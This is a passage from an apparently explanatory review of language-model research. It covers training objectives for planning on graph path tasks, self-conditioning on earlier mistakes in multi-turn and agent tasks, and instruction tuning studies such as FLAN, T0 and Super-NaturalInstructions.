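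Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, using graphs with two arms and five-node paths. Models trained to predict just one extra token reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples, while models trained the ordinary way stayed at 50% however much data they were given.

They then removed the shortcut from the task by using a tree that branches at every intermediate node, so that the previous node never determines the next. Ordinary training now gave better results with more data and larger models, which supports the view that the shortcut had been preventing this improvement. But multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so its benefit can't come only from removing the shortcut.

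Their explanation concerns how the gradient reaches the first layer. They analysed a simplified Transformer with two layers on graphs with three-node paths, such as 17→52→8. The input ends with the end node and the centre, so its last two tokens are 8 and 17. A solution needs two operations:

1. In the first layer, two positions copy the token just before them. The last position copies 8, and the 8 in the edge list copies 52.
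2. In the second layer, the last position searches the edge list for 8 and takes what that position has copied, which is 52.

The second head's target is 8, which is always just before the last position. Learning to predict it directly trains the first layer to copy the previous token, and the second layer can then learn its search.

Under ordinary training, the first layer's signal has to pass through a second layer that has not learned anything and averages all positions. The correct answer, 52, appears in the edge list but never just before the last position. Huang and colleagues proved that the gradient then pushes the first layer away from copying the previous token, which is the operation it needs.

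The proof fixes much of the network in advance, including the second head's direct access to the first layer. But Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer Transformer trained on five-arm graphs, so the mechanism is probably not confined to the simplified model.

Multi-token prediction does not always work, even on small graphs. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, argue that predicting distant tokens exactly is too hard. They train a second output to rank the vocabulary by how soon each token will next appear. At node 17, the correct ranking puts 52 first, then 8, then 31, with all other labels below. They used 300,000 examples per graph and measured the percentage of correct paths:

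| Training | 3 arms, length 3 | 3 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 3 | 5 arms, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Two tokens | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Four tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Next token and order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The two scores of 0.1 are far below guessing, which suggests that those models had not learned even the shortcut.

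### Predicting the next hidden state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, moved the extra prediction inside the network. Let $h_t$ be the hidden state at position $t$, the vector from which the Transformer computes its next-token probabilities. A small added network $f$ has to predict the next hidden state from the current one and the next reference token:

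$$\hat h_{t+1}=f\left(h_t,\,y^*_{t+1}\right)$$

The training loss adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. The first measures the distance between $\hat h_{t+1}$ and the true $h_{t+1}$, and the second measures how much the token probabilities computed from these two states differ. The network $f$ can be applied repeatedly to predict states several steps ahead. Developers can discard it after training, so ordinary generation takes no extra computation.

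The method probably works here because $f$ has no access to the edge list. It has to predict the state that follows 52, which must lead to the output 8, using only the token 52 and the state at node 17. The state at node 17 must therefore contain information about the rest of the path before the model has chosen an arm. Teoh and colleagues proved that if the model satisfies both objectives perfectly, each hidden state contains everything in the preceding text that is relevant to predicting what follows.

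Teoh and colleagues returned to the original, harder set-up, with 200,000 fixed examples and 100 labels. Next-latent prediction found nearly all paths on each of the three graph shapes they tried, the largest of which had seven arms and seven-node paths. Multi-token prediction failed on some of them. The Belief State Transformer, which adds a second Transformer that reads the text backwards, solved the two smaller graphs but not the largest. Its developers had reported better results, but with 50 labels and new graphs at every training step. For their own method, Teoh and colleagues chose how many steps ahead to predict based on the path length, so that the end node was always within range. A developer training on ordinary text would not know the right distance.

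### From graphs to language models

Node labels are random numbers, and an edge list gives no clue to the order of the nodes. Ordinary text offers more clues, since its words have meanings and much of what comes later is predictable from the subject. Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether the failure affects everyday text generation, and they did not test models larger than GPT-2 Large.

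Pretraining on text can supply some of the missing ability. When Thankaraj and colleagues fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B by ordinary teacher forcing, it perfectly solved graphs with two or five arms and paths of five nodes, where the one-billion-parameter version had only guessed. They suspect that larger models do more of the computation for later tokens in advance, an effect that Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine had earlier found to grow with model size. But the larger model still guessed on harder graphs, those with 20 arms or paths of 10 nodes.

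Training models to look ahead has so far brought only small gains on ordinary text, where large gains would be expected if teacher forcing seriously harmed planning. Teoh and colleagues pretrained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The best version of next-latent prediction raised average accuracy on standard benchmarks from 58.8% to 59.2%, but made next-token prediction on similar text slightly worse. At seven billion parameters, Zuhri and colleagues found that multi-token prediction lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, from 67.4% to 65.9%, while predicting the order of tokens raised it to 68.7%. These are weak tests of planning, though, because most of the benchmarks require only a short answer or a choice between given answers.

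The gains are much larger on puzzles in which the first step depends on the complete solution. In Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, next-latent prediction raised accuracy from 33% to 59%. Huang and colleagues tested small models on 3-SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical clauses. Predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10% to 87%. Their Countdown models improved much less, from 60% to 65%.

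The evidence on stories does not support the conjecture about plots, but it is thin. Thankaraj and colleagues trained a model on simple children's stories, with sentences from later in each story inserted as goals. GPT-4 judged this model's stories better than those of a normally trained model in only 40% of comparisons, mostly because of the endings. The method did help when a user specified the goal. GPT-4 preferred the goal-trained model's stories in 77% of those comparisons, in which the normally trained model received the goal through examples in the prompt.

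Current chatbots can also avoid the hardest part of the path-star task by writing out their reasoning before they answer. The reversed-path experiment suggests this would help because a model that has written the path backward can then copy it in reverse to get the forward path. Bachmann and Nagarajan recommend training on intermediate steps like these, but they don't see how to provide such steps for less structured work such as fiction, where the finished text rarely records the author's plan.

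## Running sums over many turns: earlier mistakes that cause later ones

The GPT-2 study used a second language model to judge what should follow a bad passage, and its judgments were unreliable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by using a task with one right answer at every step. They found that models make more mistakes when their earlier replies already contain mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning.

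### The task and a constant-error baseline

The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the user gives one word, and the model must reply with the running total and nothing else. With four entries from the sample prompt, a correct conversation goes like this:

| Turn | Word | Value | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 |
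| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 |

The model gets the knowledge from a dictionary and the plan from the user, so it only has to carry out the plan. Models made almost no errors over many turns when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. They made errors when they had to do both while keeping track of the total.

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of completing $H$ steps is $p^H$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ gives the horizon, the length of task it can complete at that rate:

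$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues think that benchmarks of short tasks understate progress because a gain of less than one percentage point in step accuracy can make the horizon ten times as long.

They tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, and larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if it got at most 95.5% of turns right.

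The models did worse than their first turn suggested because their accuracy fell as the conversation went on. A reply counts as correct if it adds the right value to the previous reply, even if that reply was wrong, so carrying a wrong total forward doesn't fully explain the drop. For example, a model that wrongly answers 58 in turn 2 can still get turn 3 right by adding −64 and answering −6.

### Rewriting the history

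Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The length stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is an effect of length. Three models with over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect, so size largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns. But size gave no protection against past errors, and the large models also became less accurate as the share of wrong replies in the history rose.

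Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found the same effect in a task where earlier answers should not matter. Models had to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement (A with T, C with G, and the reverse), so a wrong answer can't give the next step a wrong input. Corrupting earlier answers still made later ones less accurate, and correcting wrong answers helped, though by less. Accuracy also fell with length, separately from this effect, but 95% of that drop came within the first 67 letters.

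A model can carry an old error forward without making new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger with a counter that rises by one at every step. Left alone, the model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval changed one reply so that the counter was 10 too high, it was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later in all 20 runs. The model kept counting correctly from the wrong number, so by the standard used for the running sums it made no new mistakes. A reminder of the true value before each message corrected the counter within two steps.

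### What thinking and trimming change

Qwen3 can also run with thinking enabled, which means that it writes out its reasoning before it replies. In this mode its accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations:

- The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to think may make it aim for a correct answer instead of the most likely continuation.
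- The chat history leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may work on each turn more independently.

In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The models presumably added up all the words again, in which case earlier wrong totals could not have caused later mistakes.

Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not stop them from doing worse after wrong replies. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because Gemma was not trained to think as Qwen was, and its earlier reasoning also had to stay in the history, since the model stopped reasoning without it. Leaving out earlier reasoning doesn't always help, though. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping it raised Qwen3's scores by about 2–5% in conversations that involve calling software tools.

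Thinking also helps less when the model has to check the mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before solving it. On ten hard problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B fell from 65% to 41% with one wrong solution and to 30% with two. GPT-5 fell only from 89% to 86%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most benchmarks. The wrong solutions came from a pool written by several open models, so this is not strictly self-conditioning, but it shows that the result on running sums does not extend to every kind of error in the context.

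For models without thinking, Sinha and colleagues trimmed the history to the most recent turns. The fewer turns they kept, the longer Gemma3-12B lasted. Trimming also shortens the context, so removing errors can't be credited with the whole gain. Trimming works here because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, which is seldom true of real work. Asking the models to recheck the previous total was less successful. It helped Gemma at first but used up the available context, and it made almost no difference to Qwen3 with thinking.

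Trimming too much context causes its own problems, as Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD*. They had models solve a checkers puzzle with a separate call for each move, showing only the current position. This was usually more reliable than one long answer, but a wrong move became permanent, and a few hard positions caused most of the failures. OpenAI's o4-mini failed beyond size 11 with single moves, but it solved puzzles of size 13 when the researchers had it work out eight moves ahead and compared overlapping predictions. GPT-5.2 also showed a favourable form of self-conditioning, in which the later moves tended to be right if the first one was.

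### Whether this is exposure bias

Sinha and colleagues compare self-conditioning to exposure bias, which they describe as a similar token-level problem. The comparison holds if self-conditioning is caused by unfamiliar context. Long lists of wrong sums are probably rare in training text, and a model may predict badly after them for that reason alone.

The other possibility is inference, in which the model predicts well but doesn't produce what the user wants. Mistakes in human text cluster because careless writers make many of them, so a good predictor should expect more mistakes after seeing some. Sinha and colleagues lean towards this view, since they attribute the effect to the model's tendency to produce the most likely continuation.

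In an invented example, 90% of worked sums come from careful writers, who get 1% of answers wrong, and 10% come from careless writers, who get half wrong. The first answer has a 5.9% chance of being wrong. After one wrong answer, the probability that the writer is careless rises from 10% to 85%, and the chance that the next answer is also wrong rises to 43%.

This reasoning is correct for somebody else's text, but it misleads a model that wrote the wrong answer itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) proves this with an example in which one of two boxes holds a prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that has learned the expert's behaviour perfectly, but doesn't know where the prize is, picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance is one half. To avoid this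 mistake, the model would have to treat its own choice as no evidence about where the prize is. By the same logic, its own arithmetic mistake is no evidence that a careless person is writing.

Inference alone can't explain the falling accuracy. A perfect predictor of the worked sums, sampling its replies from its own probabilities, would get 5.9% of them wrong at both turn 1 and turn 100. Its mistakes would cluster in some conversations, but the average error rate would not rise. The fall needs a further cause, such as the length of the context or a model that makes more mistakes than its training text contains.

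Experiments could separate unfamiliarity from inference by changing the kind of history:

- A history of correct totals in an odd notation is unfamiliar but contains no errors, so it should do harm only if unfamiliarity is the cause.
- A history of mistakes that are common in training text is familiar, so it should do harm only if the model infers that more will follow.
- Attributing the same mistakes to another person leaves the numbers as unfamiliar as before but changes what they imply about the next reply.

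Sinha and colleagues varied the share of errors but not their kind or source. An older experiment on Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, comes closest to testing familiar mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes prompts with three solved examples, either all correct or all with a subtle bug. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Its developers doubt that unfamiliarity was a large factor, because they chose a kind of bug that is common in public code. As *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out, buggy code in the training data is likely to precede more buggy code, so a better predictor should copy the pattern more closely. The DNA results fit this explanation, since the share of errors in the whole answer mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters.

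*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and tested 14 models with no thinking step. On average, for every 100 of the user's errors they recovered from, the models recovered from only about 35 of their own. The wrong answer is equally unfamiliar in both places, so the gap favours inference over unfamiliarity as the explanation. But finding an error in its own reply may still be unfamiliar to a model, because the fine-tuning datasets Tsui examined for such models contain almost no replies that correct themselves.

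Successful remedies don't show which explanation is right either. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of self-correction closed 76% of the gap that Tsui measured. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reports fewer false inferences of the prize-box kind after fine-tuning a model on its own output, and *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports better recovery after training that starts from a model's own failed attempts. This training makes mistakes more familiar to the model and teaches it what should follow them, so it should work under either explanation.

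The evidence that inference causes self-conditioning is fairly good for code but indirect for running sums. If inference is the main cause, self-conditioning is not exposure bias in the usual sense, and predicting human text better would not remove it.

### Agents and longer tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions and reading the results. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that the cause resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). These estimates are rough because they come from reading descriptions of the failures rather than changing the agents' histories.

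In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) changed the run's history, using Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld. They paused runs partway, inserted failed actions with their error messages, and let the agent continue from the same situation with the same number of actions left. For comparison, they inserted neutral text of equal length. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, for insertions a quarter of the way and halfway through a run.

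| Inserted turns | Failures, at a quarter | Neutral, at a quarter | Failures, halfway | Neutral, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Inserting failures into the history lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than inserting neutral text, so their content does harm beyond the effect of added length. Deleting one real failure from the history raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points. These effects are small compared with the gap in ordinary runs, where the agent succeeded 40.1% of the time without errors and 6.7% when errors filled at least 40% of the history. Much of that gap probably exists because hard tasks cause both errors and failure, although the error-filled histories also contain far more errors than the researchers inserted.

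Agents often recover from their errors. *When to Intervene* (2026) examined runs with errors and found that agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they recovered from every error and 20.6% of the time when they recovered from none. After recovering from one error, they recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. Practice may explain the difference, or some types of error may be easier to fix than others.

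Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a thinking model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models date from 2025, and researchers have mostly used different tests for newer ones. On the 77 long tasks of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 48.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 41.6%, but these tasks require much more than faithful execution.

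*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) studies a task closer to the running sums. A model computes MD5, a standard algorithm that turns data into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. The paper presents this as evidence against the pessimism about compounding errors. By the horizon formula, a model needs a step accuracy of 99.65% to have even a 50% chance of finishing such a chain. The system became reliable enough partly by computing individual operations several times and comparing the answers, which catches random slips before they enter the history.

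## FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions: tasks left out of training

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested whether training a model on some instructions improves its responses to others. They trained a model, which they called FLAN, on many kinds of language task and tested it on kinds they had left out. Most of the tests were zero-shot, meaning the prompt described the task but contained no solved examples.

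### Withholding a whole type of task

Wei and colleagues started with LaMDA-PT, a decoder-only base model from Google with 137 billion parameters. They collected 62 existing research datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are instructions with gaps for the data. Up to three templates reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging whether one is positive.

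The dataset CommitmentBank tests natural language inference, which means judging whether one text implies another. One of its items looks like this in a template:

| Part of the item | Text |
|---|---|
| Passage | A conversation about riding an exercise bike, ending "I can't say that I really enjoy it." |
| Question | Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "she really enjoys it"? |
| Permitted answers | Yes; No; It's impossible to say |
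| Reference output | No |

The list of permitted answers shows the model which wording to use. Without it, the model could spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes".

Some datasets are far larger than others, so the researchers took at most 30,000 training examples from each. They sampled larger datasets more often, but gave no extra weight for examples beyond the first 3,000. Instruction tuning used about 250 million tokens, roughly one ten-thousandth of the number used to pretrain LaMDA-PT.

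A dataset counted as unseen only if the training data included nothing from its task cluster. FLAN is therefore several models, each trained without the cluster it was tested on. For example, the model tested on translation was trained on everything except translation. The model tested on inference was also trained without paraphrase detection, because two sentences that paraphrase each other also imply each other.

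### Results against the base model and GPT-3

The base model could not follow the instructions in FLAN's prompts. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Wei and colleagues therefore gave it the prompts written for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Those prompts resemble ordinary text to continue. The table gives zero-shot accuracy, or BLEU for translation. FLAN's figures are averages over its prompt templates.

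| Held-out dataset | Base model | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 |
| ANLI, round 3 (inference) | 39.3 | 34.5 | 47.0 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 21.9 | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 21.2 | 35.5 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 79.5 | 83.2 | 92.2 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 68.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 |

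FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when the researchers chose its best template on separate examples.

On some tasks the base model already had the ability, and the prompt only had to make the task clear. Five solved translations raised its French-to-English score from 7.2 to 34.7, almost the same as FLAN's. On another set of TriviaQA questions, ten solved examples raised it from 18.4 to 55.1, and FLAN scored 55.0 with none. But solved examples did not help the base model on the first two rounds of ANLI, an inference benchmark. It scored 39.0 and 37.5 with them, while FLAN scored 47.7 and 43.9 without them. Instruction tuning seems to have added something on inference that a few examples could not bring out.

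FLAN beat the base model on only three of seven tasks that test common sense or working out what a pronoun refers to. Wei and colleagues explain that these tasks ask the model to finish an incomplete sentence or paragraph, as it already learned to do in pretraining, so an instruction adds little. On ReCoRD, a similar task, FLAN scored 67.8 and GPT-3 scored 90.2. FLAN also failed at some very simple requests. It could not return the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead of answering it.

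### Training without the instructions

The gains might have come from training on many tasks rather than from the instructions. To check, the researchers trained two more versions on the same data, one with only the input and the other with the input and the dataset's name. The table's first row averages the base model's scores on the individual datasets.

| Example of a training input | Test prompt | Inference | Reading | Factual questions | Translation | Mean |
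|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no further training) | GPT-3's | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |
| The dog runs. | Instruction | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| [Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs. | Instruction | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| [Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs. | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Please translate this sentence to French: "The dog runs." | Instruction | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |

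Training on bare inputs left the model about where it started on average. Dataset names produced roughly half of FLAN's gain, so part of the benefit comes from any label that tells the tasks apart. (The high inference score in the fourth row comes mostly from CommitmentBank, which has only 56 test examples.)

### Why small models got worse, and why T0 did not

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with five model sizes. Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it at 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. They suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks uses up a small model's capacity, while a large model has enough left to learn the general skill of following instructions. They did not test this explanation.

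T0, released a month later, generalised to held-out tasks with only 11 billion parameters. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, built it from T5, an encoder–decoder model, and trained it on 39 datasets. They held out four types of task at once, including inference, so they could test one model on all four. T0 improved on its base model on all 11 held-out datasets and matched or beat GPT-3 on nine. A version with 3 billion parameters also improved, so lack of capacity can't be a general explanation for the smaller FLAN models' results.

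Sanh and colleagues point to two differences that might explain the conflict. The first is pretraining. T5 learned to fill in missing pieces of text before it learned to continue text, whereas LaMDA-PT only learned to continue it. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) supports this explanation. In its experiments, the best models straight after pretraining were decoder-only models trained on next-token prediction. After further training on many tasks, the best were encoder–decoder models pretrained to fill in missing text.

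The second difference is the variety of the prompts. One of T0's prompts for detecting paraphrases is written as if by a website administrator who wants to merge duplicate questions. Increasing the number of prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 raised T0's median score on 8 of the 11 datasets, while extra templates made almost no difference to FLAN. But T0 improved substantially even with one prompt per dataset, so variety is probably the less important of the two differences.

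The baselines were also prompted differently. T0's base model received the same instructions as T0, which untuned models handle badly, while FLAN's base model received prompts that suited it. This makes T0's gain over its base model look larger, but doesn't affect the comparison with GPT-3.

### More tasks or more examples

In the FLAN experiments, performance on held-out tasks kept rising as the researchers increased the number of training clusters from one to seven, although sentiment analysis added little. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of variety with a much larger collection. With 88 contributors, they assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types. Each task has a written definition, 57 words long on average, and most have examples of good and bad answers. They trained T5 models, which they called Tk-Instruct, on 757 of the tasks. The English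 test used 119 tasks of other types, and no training task shared a source dataset with a test task.

The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an output shares with the reference, allowing gaps. All the models received the task definition and two solved examples.

| Model | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the output of a solved example | – | 28.5 |
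| T5, no instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT (GPT-3 tuned with human feedback) | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct had an advantage over the other models because its training instructions had the same layout as the test instructions. T0 barely beat the untuned T5, and Wang and colleagues suspect that T0's training prompts were too different in style from the test instructions. If so, T0 had learned to handle new tasks only when they were described in a familiar way.

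Tk-Instruct also did worse when its instructions took a different form in testing than in training. A 3-billion-parameter version trained only on definitions scored 45.0 when tested with definitions and 36.4 with two solved examples. A version trained only on solved examples scored 49.3 with examples and 22.4 with definitions. A version trained on both scored well with either.

The number of tasks mattered much more than the number of examples. Performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, but using more than 64 examples per task didn't improve it. Later work with small curated datasets reduced the number of examples further. Larger models also did better, and more tasks could make up for a smaller model. A T5 with 770 million parameters and 757 training tasks scored 48.0, while one with 3 billion parameters and 128 tasks scored 48.4.

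Google's researchers enlarged their own collection to 1,836 tasks and used it to tune the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, producing Flan-PaLM. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained smaller T5 models on random subsets of the same collection, ranging from 8 tasks to the full set. Their main held-out test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. MMLU scores rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks, and only the smallest model peaked before the full set. Scores on tasks included in training peaked at around 200 tasks, then fell more for smaller models than for larger ones. The larger drop in smaller models gives some support to the idea of limited capacity, but not to the claim that models below 8 billion parameters fail to generalise.

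### Worked reasoning and reversed tasks

The collection also includes examples whose reference output gives the reasoning steps before the answer. Longpre and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 with this and other components removed one at a time. The last column shows scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, with prompts that ask for reasoning. All scores are zero-shot.

| Training data | Tasks seen in training | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
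|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 73.8 | 50.3 | 33.9 |
| Without worked reasoning | 73.3 | 47.5 | 18.2 |
| Without reversed tasks | 73.8 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| Without balancing the sources | 71.2 | 45.4 | 13.8 |
| Without prompts containing solved examples | 72.5 | 47.3 | 18.6 |

Removing worked reasoning from the training data lowered scores by almost 16 points on the reasoning prompts but by only half a point on the training tasks. Removing reversed tasks, such as writing a question to fit an answer, made no difference on the training tasks but lowered the MMLU score by almost nine points. Scores on the training tasks alone would therefore have given a developer no reason to keep the reversed tasks.

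The MMLU figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used MMLU scores to help decide how much weight to give each source. They are still useful for comparison with Meta's OPT-IML, which scored 49.1, slightly less than the 3-billion-parameter T5. OPT-IML had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 2,000 tasks, nearly all of which were also in Google's collection. Differences in pretraining or prompt layout must have mattered more than its size.

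More recent work measures variety without counting tasks. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) selects instructions by how wide a range they cover and how much information they add within that range. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept improving as the selected set grew from 10,000 to 20,000 to 50,000 instructions.

### Whether to train on the instruction too

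The usual loss counts only the answer tokens, as *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) sets out. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) replaces the 0 and 1 of this loss with adjustable weights:

$$m_t=\begin{cases}\lambda_r & \text{if } s_t \text{ belongs to the answer}\\ \lambda_p & \text{if } s_t \text{ belongs to the instruction}\end{cases}$$

The researchers tried values of $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_p$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with five models and three training sets. The usual choice, $\lambda_r=1$ and $\lambda_p=0$, never gave the best average over five benchmarks. This is only weak evidence against the usual choice, because if all 35 usable pairs of weights were equally good, any given pair would still have about a 65% chance of never coming first in 15 comparisons.

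*Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) compared training with and without the instruction in the loss, using Llama 3.1 8B and 30,000 synthetic examples. Including the instruction raised the average score from 38.7 to 39.4, or from 29.7 to 31.8 excluding English and French. The instructions may have served as extra text in languages the model had rarely seen. The effect is small, though, and comes from one model and one dataset. T0 learned to handle new tasks with a loss that never covered its input, so including the instruction isn't necessary for that.

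### How new the held-out tasks were

Withholding a cluster doesn't guarantee that the test is unlike the training data. One item in BoolQ, a FLAN reading dataset, has a passage on Canadian citizenship and a yes-or-no question that starts "Can we conclude that". The inference item about the exercise bike has almost the same wording. BoolQ stayed in the training data when Wei and colleagues tested inference, so the model had already been trained on a very similar task from another cluster. They acknowledge that assigning tasks to clusters is partly subjective.

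On 13 of 14 less familiar tasks from BIG-bench, a collection that includes logic puzzles and common misconceptions, at least one version of T0 also beat every baseline model.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, asked what the models had learned from the instructions themselves. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions after altering the instructions in one of two ways:

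- They cut the definitions down to a list of permitted labels for classification tasks, and removed them completely for all other tasks.
- They kept the definitions but replaced the solved example with a wrong one in the right format.

Models trained on the reduced definitions did almost as well on held-out tasks as models trained on the originals. Wrong examples did almost no harm with up to 50 training items per task and slight harm with 200.

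Much of the gain on classification came from learning the answer format. Before tuning, the model gave a permitted label 27% of the time and was right 13% of the time. After training on one item per task, those figures rose to 97% and 43%, but guessing at random among the permitted labels would score 42.6%. With 200 items per task, accuracy rose to 52%, about nine points better than guessing.

Much of T0's poor result on these tasks also comes from answers in the wrong format. Only 65% of its classification answers were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to those labels, its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 51.3%. A small Tk-Instruct model scored 47.1% under the same restriction.

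These experiments don't show that models ignore instructions. When the definition was missing, the model could still work out the task from two correct examples in the prompt, and when the examples were wrong, it still had the definition. FLAN's prompts had no examples, which probably explains why removing the instructions hurt its performance much more. Wrong examples also lowered scores when Kung and Peng used them in testing, so the models were using the examples. Answer format can't explain T0's original results, because Sanh and colleagues scored the model by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, which rules out answers in the wrong form.

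Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Reducing the definitions at test time lowered its score from 44.4 to 34.8 on tasks that require writing, so this model relied heavily on the definitions.

### Instructions that contradict the usual task

Most held-out tests ask for the usual response, such as the right answer to a question. A model can do well on them by recognising the type of task, even if it makes little use of the instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested instruction following separately by asking models for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to a sum. They used instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and counted only the questions that a model got right under normal instructions.

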